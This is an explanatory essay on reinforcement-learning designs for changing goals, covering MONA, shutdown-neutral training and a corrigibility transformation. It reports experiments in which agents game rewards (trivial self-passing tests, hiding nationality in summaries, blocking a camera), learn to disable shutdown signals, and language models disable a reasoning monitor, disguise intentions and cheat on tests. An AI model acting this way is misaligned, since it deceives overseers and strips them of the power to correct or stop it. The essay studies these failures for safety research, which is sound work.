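A neural network uses the same weights for every goal, so what it learns for one goal can change its estimates for others, which can't happen between the rows of a table. A common training method adds to this risk. After a trip that happened to pass through s3, it treats s3 as if it had been the goal, which lets the agent learn something from every trip. But this also teaches the network that s3 is sometimes the goal. If the network doesn't separate goals well, s3 could keep some of the value it had as a goal when the actual goal is the door.

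Goal-conditioned networks generalise badly in at least one way. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) plots the values that a standard network learned in a maze. States close to the goal in a straight line had high values even when the walking route was long, "as if the value is leaked through the maze walls". Penedones and colleagues found the same error with a single goal.

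A network whose structure forces its outputs to behave like travel distances reduced the error in the mazes, but tended to do worse than a standard network at handling objects with a robot arm. Kang and colleagues instead train one network to place states and another to place goals in the same abstract space, and use the negative of the distance between the two points as the value. Combined with planning through intermediate goals, this method had the best results on 20 of 22 datasets. They measured how often agents reached their goals, but measuring the leak L after each change of the goal input would be needed to show how much value from an old goal remains after a switch.

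Some agents also choose their own goals. Gershman describes one that alternates between choosing a goal and pursuing it. This saves computation because the agent doesn't have to consider every other goal at each step, but for the same reason the agent may keep pursuing a bad goal. If it chose goals by value alone, it would also keep choosing the nearest achievable goal.

Gershman proposes choosing goals by how much their true value exceeds the agent's estimate. If the true value is 0.81 and the estimate is 0.30, the goal's appeal is 0.51. As the estimate approaches 0.81, the appeal drops to zero and the agent moves on. This makes sense for an agent that explores, but an agent that delivers parcels would lose interest once it was good at the job. A mixed version also counts part of the value itself. In both versions, a goal's appeal fades because the agent has learned how to reach it, which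 may happen long before or after anyone wants the goal to end.

### Goals that the agent ignores

An agent doesn't need to use its goal input if the situation always reveals the goal, and an input it ignores has no effect. The best recent evidence comes from robots controlled by a *vision-language-action model*, which produces movements from camera images and a written instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that got them. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar comparison on another set of robot tasks, LIBERO, with success rates of 92.3% without instructions and 96.2% with them. In both cases, the scene mostly determined the task, so the model could work out what to do from the image.

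These models look competent until the instruction changes and the scene stays the same. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by, for example, asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where the original task was to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot given a meaningless string such as "xxx" still reached for the salad dressing. When the researchers removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the place where it usually stood.

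The models still respond to language to some extent. Fei and colleagues found that a blank instruction made little difference to one model on one group of tasks but considerably hurt its performance on long tasks. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) finds that changing the instruction can change what the robot does, but often by triggering another task from its training instead of the requested one. A measurement of the model's internal state identified the task the robot carried out in 34 of 45 cases, compared with only 22 for the wording of the instruction.

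*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) separates two errors that could look the same from outside. In a *scene shortcut*, the robot arm goes to the old place even though the instruction has changed. In an *instruction shortcut*, it goes to where the requested object stood during training, even though the object has moved. Only the scene shortcut ignores the goal, since a robot with an instruction shortcut still uses the goal but relies on an outdated location. The paper's remedy for instruction shortcuts more than doubled the success rate on one group of tasks with moved objects.

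Most of these robots learned by copying demonstrations, so they had no stored values to leak, and the objects they reached for were the goals of their old tasks. But the same thing could happen to a reinforcement learner that had pursued only one goal in each place. A designer can guard against this by training with several goals in the same scene and check for it by changing only the goal.

### Visit counts multiplied by the current reward

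The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, splits value into two parts. One is a table M of how often the agent expects to enter each state, with later visits discounted. The other is a list r of the rewards for entering each state. The value of a state is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · r(s′)

where the sum runs over every state s′ the agent might enter. For an agent that always walks straight to G, M looks like this:

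| Starting from | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| s1 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| s2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 |
| s3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 |
| s4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only G has a reward, so each state's value is its entry in the last column multiplied by 1. When the designer sets r(G) to zero, all five values become zero in one step, although M hasn't changed. Murphy points out that this method takes little computation, as stored values do, and has much of the flexibility of planning.

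An agent that isn't told about the change has to visit G to discover it, but it learns faster than the plain table agent. In the earlier example, where the agent could wait in s0 for a total value of 0.5, the plain table agent made six fruitless trips. With the same step size of 0.5, one visit to G halves this agent's estimate of r(G) and every value that depends on it. The estimated value of setting out from s0 falls from 0.656 to 0.328, which is less than the value of waiting, so the agent stays put after one trip.

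The last column of M is the same as the row for G in the goal-conditioned table. This is because goal-conditioned value can measure either how far away a goal is or how often the agent will be there, as *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) explains. When the goal changes, a goal-conditioned agent switches to a different policy, whereas M describes only one policy.

The old goal can still influence the agent here. Suppose the designer closes G, opens the door beside s0 with a reward of 0.5, and offers 0.1 for the first visit to s4. The agent never used the door, so M contains no visits to it, and the only reward the agent can foresee from s2 is the one at s4, worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. It therefore walks to s4, although going back to the door would be worth 0.405. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) notes that M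 alone isn't enough to find the best policy for a new reward.

The agent hasn't learned the new route, but this isn't leaked value by the earlier definition. M correctly gives the value of continuing to follow the old policy, which can't exceed the value of following the best one. So L can be zero or negative but not positive, as long as r is up to date and the corridor itself hasn't changed.

A change in the corridor itself can produce a positive L. If a wall goes up between s2 and s3 while G still has its reward, the agent can no longer reach it, but M still gives s0 a value of 0.656. *Uncertainty-aware transfer across tasks using hybrid model-based successor feature reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that any change in how states follow one another also changes the correct M. The visit counts in M stay out of date until the agent relearns them.

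Large environments have too many states for such a table. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) replaces individual states with features and calculates the reward as a weighted sum of those features. In principle, the agent then has to relearn only the weights when the reward changes.

Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a ten-by-ten grid, moving the goal to a different corner every 100 episodes. The agent with successor features averaged 34.5 steps per episode, while one that stored ordinary action values averaged 99.5. But both agents restarted with almost random exploration each time the goal moved, which helped them. In another test, the successor-feature agent chose 30% of its actions at random throughout, with no restart. It learned the first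 goal, then hit the 200-step limit when the goal moved, and did well again only when a similar goal returned. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that the features depend too much on the old policy to transfer directly to a new one.

### Planning again before each action

The corridor's planner keeps no old value for s3 once its model represents G as closed. *The LoCA Regret* describes the ideal case, in which the agent updates its model after each observation and plans again before every action.

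Most practical planners look only a few steps ahead and use a stored value for everything after that. MuZero, a planner that learned to play Atari games very efficiently, failed the original test in *The LoCA Regret* after the reward changed in one place. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to its stored values, which it updates only for states on the paths it has taken. A neural-network planner they built also forgot distant rewards, as DreamerV2 had. These tests date from 2020 and 2022, so they don't show how well current planners would do. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes harder versions of the test, with random rewards and changes in how the environment works.

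Leakage can also return when designers, to save time, train a fast policy to imitate the planner's choices and then let that policy act on its own. If they do this in the corridor while G is open, the imitator learns to step forward in every state. It will still do so after G closes, even if the planner would now stay in s0. Giving the imitator the goal as an input may help, but only if it uses that input.

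A safer compromise is to save the planner's results and delete them all whenever the goal changes. This requires a reliable signal of the change, which is easy to provide when a person cancels a task through the agent's software, but harder when the agent has to infer from experience that a reward is gone.

### Rewards that count only inside a subtask

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning* divides a task into subtasks. A low-level policy learns to carry out each one, and a high-level policy chooses which subtask to do. To learn a subtask, the agent may need a *pseudo-reward*, an artificial reward for completing it that has no effect outside that subtask.

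Suppose one subtask in the corridor is to reach s3, with a pseudo-reward of 1. Within the subtask, s2 is worth 1, s1 0.9 and s0 0.81. The high-level policy estimates the subtask's value only from the real reward that follows, not from these numbers, so when G closes and its estimates reflect the change, it stops choosing the subtask.

This works only if the agent keeps the two kinds of reward separate. If the pseudo-reward entered the high-level estimates, the agent would value going from s0 to s3 at 0.81, even with G closed. It would then choose s3 over a door with a reward of 0.5, which is the same problem of conflated reward.

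Pseudo-rewards can also affect the whole task even when the agent keeps them separate from the task's real rewards. Suppose a subtask is to leave a room by either of two exits, which earn the same pseudo-reward. One exit is 2 steps away but leaves 10 more steps to the goal, while the other is 4 steps away and leaves 2 more. The low-level policy takes the nearer exit, so the whole trip takes 12 steps instead of 6. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.9, this reduces the trip's value from about 0.59 to 0.31. The designer could fix this by giving the better exit a larger pseudo-reward, but would have to revise the pseudo-rewards if the goal moved.

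A subtask may also continue after it no longer serves its goal. If the high-level policy chooses again only when a subtask finishes, an agent on its way to s3 will keep going even if someone closes G during the trip. Letting the agent stop a subtask at any time could avoid this, but agents that learn when to stop often end up stopping at almost every step. Designers therefore add a penalty for stopping, which can make the agent slow to drop a subtask that no longer helps.

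Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, set the penalty to the value the agent would lose by switching. If the current behaviour is worth 0.8 and the best alternative 0.6, the penalty should be 0.2. If the alternative is at least as good, there should be no penalty. They tested this in a game where the agent steers a ball past obstacles to a target, which they moved after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, their agent succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed penalty, though results varied widely across the ten runs.

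Their agent learned its behaviours from the task reward, without pseudo-rewards, so the experiment is evidence only about when to stop a behaviour. The penalty also comes from the agent's stored values, which may still favour the old behaviour just after the target moves. The penalty will then discourage the agent from dropping that behaviour, so the design depends on the values adjusting quickly.

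### The cost of keeping the link

Storing the goal with the value takes more memory. In an environment with 1,000 states, a plain table of values has 1,000 entries. A successor table has a million, as does a goal-conditioned table in which any state can be the goal. Using neural networks or features instead of a full table saves memory but reintroduces errors of generalisation. Learning can also be slower. Lehnert and colleagues found that their successor-feature agent took longer than the ordinary agent to learn its first goal, because it also had to learn the rewards.

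Planning from scratch uses less memory but needs more computation for each decision. In the corridor, the planning agent makes five sweeps over five states with two actions each, which is 50 small calculations before every step, while the table agent only compares a few stored numbers. With four actions to choose from at each step, an agent that considers every possible sequence of ten actions has to check more than a million sequences.

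Planning can still need less data. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) compared planning in a learned model with several methods that don't plan, including goal-conditioned ones, for agents that learned only from recorded experience. Planning did better in unfamiliar layouts and with limited data, while the other methods excelled with plenty of good data.

Whether the extra storage is worthwhile depends mainly on how often goals change and whether the agent is still learning. For a robot whose goal changes once a year, making six fruitless trips is better than storing a million entries. An assistant with dozens of temporary preferences a day would waste a similar amount of effort after each change. If learning is switched off, the agent never stops making the fruitless trips, so it needs some way to take in the current goal while it acts.

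## Limiting how far ahead and how much the agent cares

Designers can also weaken the preference itself, so that the agent has less to gain from an old goal or from protecting it. They can shorten the time over which the agent cares about reward, let the reward run out, or build an agent that accepts being stopped or given a new goal. Several of these designs come with proofs about ideal agents, but there is less evidence from trained agents.

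### Shorter horizons

With a discount factor of 0.9, the corridor agent in s0 values the walk to G at 0.6561. With a discount factor of 0.5, it values the walk at only 0.0625. If the agent also gets a reward of 0.05 for each step it waits in s0, waiting indefinitely is worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.1, so the agent never leaves s0, even while G is open. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.5, which is less than 0.6561, so the agent walks to G.

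The lower discount factor therefore prevents wasted trips from s0 after G closes, but only by preventing the useful trips before that. It doesn't shrink the leak everywhere, either. Here is L just after G closes, when the best an agent can do is walk back to s0 and wait:

| Discount factor | s0 | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.156 | 0.279 | 0.405 | 0.536 | 0.672 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.488 | 0.994 |

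The leak grows relative to G because the stored value of s4 is still 1, while the reward for waiting four steps away is now worth almost nothing.

Short horizons help more with conflated reward. A repeatable bonus for entering s3 kept the agent from reaching G once the bonus exceeded about 0.19. At a discount factor of 0.5, the bonus has to exceed 0.75 to have this effect, because later rounds of the loop count for so little. Short horizons don't help with adopted means, because the competing goals still lead to the same steps in training.

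A deadline is a stricter limit. The agent cares about reward up to a set time and not at all afterwards, so its preference lapses without anyone sending a signal. A deadline can also leave no time for resistance. A planner five steps from G with a deadline of five steps has no spare step to turn the lock that stops the designer from closing G, though with a deadline of six it does. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, think such a timer would help, but warn that there may be no duration both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

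### Approval in place of foresight

At a discount factor of zero, the agent has no reason to prefer either direction until it is next to G. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, have an overseer supply the direction instead. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer looks ahead, and the agent is trained as if nothing came after the current step.

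The method targets the *multi-step reward hack*, a plan that gets a high reward in a way the designer doesn't want and needs at least two steps to work. People may be unable to recognise such a plan even while watching it. If later rewards never affect how strongly training reinforces an earlier action, the plan's eventual reward can't reinforce its first step.

But approval reintroduces value for route states through the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent behaves optimally if the approval for an action equals the value, under the best policy, of the state it leads to. In the corridor, an overseer who discounts that value by one step would approve a step from s2 to s3 at 0.81 and a step back to s1 at 0.656. These are the same values the table agent learned, now held by the overseer instead of the agent.

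The myopic agent avoids the trap because it never adds up the approvals. In s4, entering G gives a reward of 1 and stepping back gives an approval of 0.81, so the agent enters G. An ordinary agent with a discount factor of 0.9, trained on the same numbers as rewards, would go back and forth between s4 and s3 forever, because the loop is worth (0.81 + 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.81), or about 8.5. In the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, the learned rewards that trapped a far-sighted agent would not trap a myopic one, because moving on still gives a slightly higher reward than staying.

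This works only if the overseer ranks the options correctly. The human raters in Pong, who cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, would teach a myopic agent the same preference.

Stale value now depends on how well informed the overseer is. Suppose the designer closes G and tells the overseer, who stops approving of the walk. With the usual step size of 0.5, the agent's estimate for setting out falls from 0.656 to 0.328 after one trip. Waiting still scores 0.5 (a reward of 0.05 plus an approval of 0.45), so the agent stops setting out after one wasted trip instead of six. The overseer corrects the first step directly, so the correction doesn't have to travel back through the corridor.

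If nobody tells the overseer that entering G gives nothing, the agent does worse than the table agent. It learns this itself, but it still gets approval for stepping into s3 and s4, so it ends up moving back and forth between them. The agent's fruitless trips can't correct the approval, because approval in MONA must not depend on what the agent's action led to. If it did, multi-step hacks would become possible again.

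### What MONA did in experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both the same rewards. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that its own code could easily pass. It earned a high measured reward but scored poorly on separate, properly written tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

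In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions changed when the researchers swapped the nationality. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

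The third setting was a small grid in which the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in, collecting the reward twice. A myopic agent given accurate approval pushed in a single box. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still behaved well and did not block the camera.

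An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues showed why approval should not depend on outcomes. In the loan setting, they computed approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision. The agent was still myopic, but it again learned to hide hints about nationality in its summaries because the frozen copy picked up on them. Less obviously, outcomes could also influence approval through forecasters. Traders in a prediction market might notice a hidden hint and correctly predict a good score, which would lead the overseer to approve the summary.

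None of these experiments withdrew a goal, so they don't measure leaked value directly. They do show that training with a short horizon can prevent an agent from exploiting a faulty reward over several steps. The agent can still exploit faults within a single step. For example, the programming agent could write code that checks for the expected test inputs and returns the stored answers.

The main theoretical result is that, when a MONA agent chooses an action, its objective gives it a reason to influence the immediate state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. It still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current action. Farquhar and colleagues also say that removing an incentive for a behaviour doesn't guarantee the behaviour is absent. A longer horizon doesn't reliably earn more reward. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead gets 91 and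 one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

The result also doesn't cover goals a network might pick up in training. In the keys-and-chests mazes, an overseer would rightly approve of every key as long as there were plenty of chests. The agent would then get a direct reward for each key, where before it got none, so it could plausibly become more attached to keys, though nobody seems to have tested this.

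MONA also prevents an agent from learning strategies whose value its overseer can't see, such as the move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, where they thought developers could still catch and fix most reward hacking. But they prove that when approval is accurate and based on an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, so it can improve on imitation.

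### Rewards that run out

A designer can make a reward shrink each time the agent collects it, as food becomes less rewarding with each mouthful. Suppose the reward at G is 1 on the first visit and halves with each visit after that. The agent returns to s0 after each trip, and waiting there is worth 0.5. It therefore makes the first trip, which is worth 0.656, but not the second, which is worth 0.328.

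As with the goal that pays once a day, this works only if the agent's state description records how many visits it has made.

In *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards*, Ted Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) adapted the successor representation to rewards that shrink with repeat visits. In addition to the usual discount γ, their version applies another factor of λ, between 0 and 1, for each repeat visit to a state. If an agent enters the same state on three successive steps, with γ at 0.9, the ordinary count is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. With λ at 0.5, it is 1 + 0.45 + 0.2025, or about 1.65. Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary version, while 0 counts only the first visit. Both versions protect against stale value by keeping the current rewards in a separate list, and discounting repeat visits adds nothing to that protection.

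Satiation works best against conflated reward because it limits the total reward an agent can get from a mistaken bonus. A constant bonus of 0.2 for entering s3 was enough to trap the corridor agent. If the bonus halves with every visit, the agent has already collected the first 0.2 by the time it reaches s4. Going back once before entering G is then worth 0.1 + 0.81 = 0.91, less than the 1 for going straight in. The agent could never collect more than 0.4 in bonuses, however many times it returned. But if the bonus recovers over time, as hunger does, the agent may start going back for it.

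A proposal from 2026 applies satiation to preferences that an AI has already acquired, some of which may take few resources to satisfy. A language model might, for example, want high scores for their own sake because a high score accompanied every success in training. Developers would find out what the AI wants by offering it choices, including gambles, and then provide it as long as nobody catches the AI undermining their control. A small bonus for good work would give the AI a reason to keep trying.

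Suppose the AI's score runs from 0 to 1 and it expects 0.4 from honest work. Cheating scores 1 if it goes unnoticed and 0 if it is caught, so the AI will cheat whenever its chance of getting away with it is above 0.4. If the developers guarantee 0.95 for honest work and add 0.05 times the task score, honest work is worth 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.97, and the AI will cheat only if that chance is above 0.97. The threshold falls if the AI doubts the guarantee. If it thinks the developers have an 80% chance of keeping their promise, it will cheat when the chance is above about 0.78 (0.8 × 0.97).

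Satisfying an AI's desire for high scores makes the desire easier to live with but doesn't remove it. The AI would still give things up for a high score if that desire were no longer being satisfied. It might also put in less effort once its score was nearly guaranteed. The more serious objection is that satisfying one motive gives the others more influence. If an AI mainly wants high scores but also has a weak desire for long-term power, satisfying the first leaves the second as the main influence on its behavior.

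No experiment has tested the proposal with trained agents. Finding out what an AI wants may also be harder than it sounds. In two informal trials, Claude Opus 4.6 largely denied having preferences of this kind, though in one it reluctantly picked a charity donation.

### Not caring when the run ends

An agent can care a great deal about a goal and still be indifferent to when somebody switches it off. Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, where a trajectory is one complete run, up to shutdown. The agent prefers runs in which it achieves more, but only when comparing runs that end at the same time. It has no preference between runs of different lengths. Thornley and colleagues define having no preference as choosing at random.

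Suppose that turning the lock beside s0 in the corridor takes one step and stops the designer from switching the agent off. The run will last either three steps or ten, and the agent can collect G's reward once. It can't reach G in a three-step run, whether or not it turns the lock. In a ten-step run, going straight to G is worth 0.656 and turning the lock first is worth 0.590. Turning the lock makes the longer run more likely, but the agent gives that no weight, so it leaves the lock alone.

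Training an agent to choose at random takes some care, because ordinary rewards favour whichever length pays more. Thornley and colleagues have the agent play the same small game many times and reduce its reward for lengths it has already chosen often. In round i, collecting a coin of value c gives

reward = 0.9^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the largest total coin value available at this length. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in the first round. In the second round, the multiplier is about 0.95 (0.9^0.5) if it chooses long again and about 1.05 (0.9^−0.5) if it chooses short. The agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't deliberately alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that, when there is more than one round, the best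 policy chooses each length equally often and collects as much coin value as possible at the length it chooses.

In their main experiment, a run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. A coin worth 3 was the best available in a long run and a coin worth 2 in a short one. They trained ten agents with the new reward and ten with an ordinary one, using tables instead of neural networks, for 131,072 rounds each. They measured two things:

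| | Ordinary reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality (randomness of the chosen length, at most 1) | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| Usefulness (share of the available coin value collected) | 0.936 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button. Their neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to choosing the same length about 97% of the time. The other agents pressed the button about half the time and went for the right coin whether or not they pressed it. They took about as long as the ordinary agents to learn to collect coins.

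The formula requires m, the most an agent could achieve in a given time, which may be unknown in real tasks. In another test, the researchers left m out and made one coin worth between a hundredth and a hundred times as much as the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, which corresponds to a split of about 89 to 11, as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other.

These results are about choosing at random when the length of the run is certain. Resisting shutdown is usually a gamble, in which the agent gives something up to change the odds. To extend the results to such gambles, Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent with no preference between two lengths would be foolish to give anything up for a better chance of one of them. That would be like freely deciding to settle a question by flipping a coin, then paying to have the coin biased. The argument is plausible, but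 it rests on assumptions about how advanced agents will choose, and they call it somewhat speculative. The grid experiments don't test it.

Hudson objects that the agent may perform worse and that it may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain. The second problem arises because the agent compares only runs of equal length, so when it considers a run that continues after the command, it doesn't account for how unlikely that run is.

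The design also deals only with resistance to shutdown and does not address any of the three forms of leaked value. An agent that is neutral about when it stops can still have an old value stored for s3. It can also still resist a change of goal. If the designer closes G but leaves the agent running for just as long, the runs with G open and G closed have the same length, so the agent prefers the one in which G stays open and would turn a lock that kept it open. For the neutrality to apply, training would have to count the change of goal as the end of the run.

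### Goals that accept a change

Hudson's *corrigibility transformation* (ICML 2026) directly addresses goal changes. It takes almost any goal and constructs a *corrigible* version, which gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes that people send through an agreed channel.

First, the designer lets the agent refuse a change as part of any action, with no extra effort. The agent then has no reason to put effort into preventing changes some other way, such as by turning a lock. Next, the designer makes the agent myopic and sets the reward for each action to the total reward that action would be expected to bring under the original goal if the agent refused all changes. The agent gets this reward whether or not it refuses. Finally, the designer adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

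In the corridor, suppose there is a 50% chance that the designer will try to close G before the agent arrives, and δ is 0.01. The agent's options in s0 are worth:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go to G, refuse changes | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Go to G, accept changes | 0.328 | 0.666 |
| Turn the lock, refuse changes | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Turn the lock, accept changes | 0.590 | 0.600 |

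Under the transformed goal, the best action is to walk straight to G and let the designer close it. The earlier planner, which could not refuse without a penalty, would turn the lock at these odds.

Hudson proves that this works in general for an ideal agent, with no loss of performance until somebody requests a change. The two main conditions are that the original goal must not include its own survival as an end in itself, and that the environment must respond to the agent's actions, not to its goal. No other corrigible goal performs better when judged by the original goal. The agent also has no reason to tamper with its reward, because it receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out.

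The transformation makes the ideal agent unwilling to give up reward to prevent changes, but the agent is still indifferent to preventing them when it would lose no reward. If the lock were on the way to G and took no time to turn, the agent might turn it. Hudson therefore advises setting up the channel so that blocking it always reduces the agent's reward.

The transformed reward consists almost entirely of value, so it would be an extreme case of conflated reward for a far-sighted agent. As with MONA, this is safe because the agent is myopic. But here the predictions come from the AI's own critic instead of a human overseer, so they can become outdated once the agent has let the designer close G.

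In the first experiment with trained agents, a small neural network had to reach a target by crossing a tile that sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. The network could also press a button that disabled the signal. With only this signal active, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 92% of 64 training runs, about as often as the signal came. Ordinary agents learned to refuse and accepted it in 8%. Giving agents a large reward for accepting shutdown raised this to only 9%. When Hudson removed the option to refuse and kept the ordinary reward, the agents pressed the button in 80% of runs. In a second experiment, where agents collected fruit, a large reward worked nearly as well as the transformation, but it sometimes led agents to ignore ripe fruit and look for an update.

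Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. The models faced programming tests that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt gave passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that the model could disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%.

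The models still cheated on about 92% of the tasks, as the theory predicts, because the transformation changes how an agent responds to correction but keeps the rest of its goal. Hudson changed only the prompt, so the result shows that these models can follow a description of a corrigible goal, but not whether training would instil one. Hudson expects that it would, even in networks that don't neatly pursue any goal, because training would always reward accepting a change more than refusing it.

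### Working towards shutdown

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go further in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025) by proposing agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get useful work from such an agent by shutting it down once the work was done. In the corridor, the designer would switch the agent off when it entered G and reward it for being off. Every state people want the agent to reach, including G, would then be a route state.

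Such an agent is attractive because it has no reason to resist being switched off or to gather power that outlasts its task. Goldstein and Robinson also see it as an alarm, because if the agent became able to break out of its restrictions, it would probably use that ability to shut itself down, and people would learn of the danger with little harm done.

Thornley and colleagues object that the agent might misbehave on purpose so that people shut it down. It might also do serious harm to make sure nobody could ever turn it on again. In both cases the agent reaches its goal without the intended means, as one should expect if it doesn't value those means. A little leaked value would be useful here, since an agent that had come to care about the work itself would have less reason to skip it.

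Conflated reward can give a system a reason to avoid shutdown. Marklund and colleagues' hypothetical system earned a reward for each step towards shutdown, so it could gain by staying on and repeating the steps. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 1 and the designer adds a reward for saving files, which the system can do at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, saving files forever is worth ten times the added reward, so any added reward above 0.1 is enough to keep the system running. A potential that falls to zero at shutdown would remove the problem. So would a bonus that the system can collect only once, if it is too small to justify a detour.

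Training could also teach the agent the wrong goal. If people always switch the agent off when it finishes its work, its experience fits both "finish the work" and "be shut down". An agent that learns the first goal has the usual reason to stay on until it has finished. The designer could separate the two goals by sometimes offering a shutdown that doesn't depend on the work, but that would teach the agent to look for ways to be shut down without doing the work. Goldstein and Robinson make a philosophical argument and didn't train an agent to test which of these lessons it would learn.
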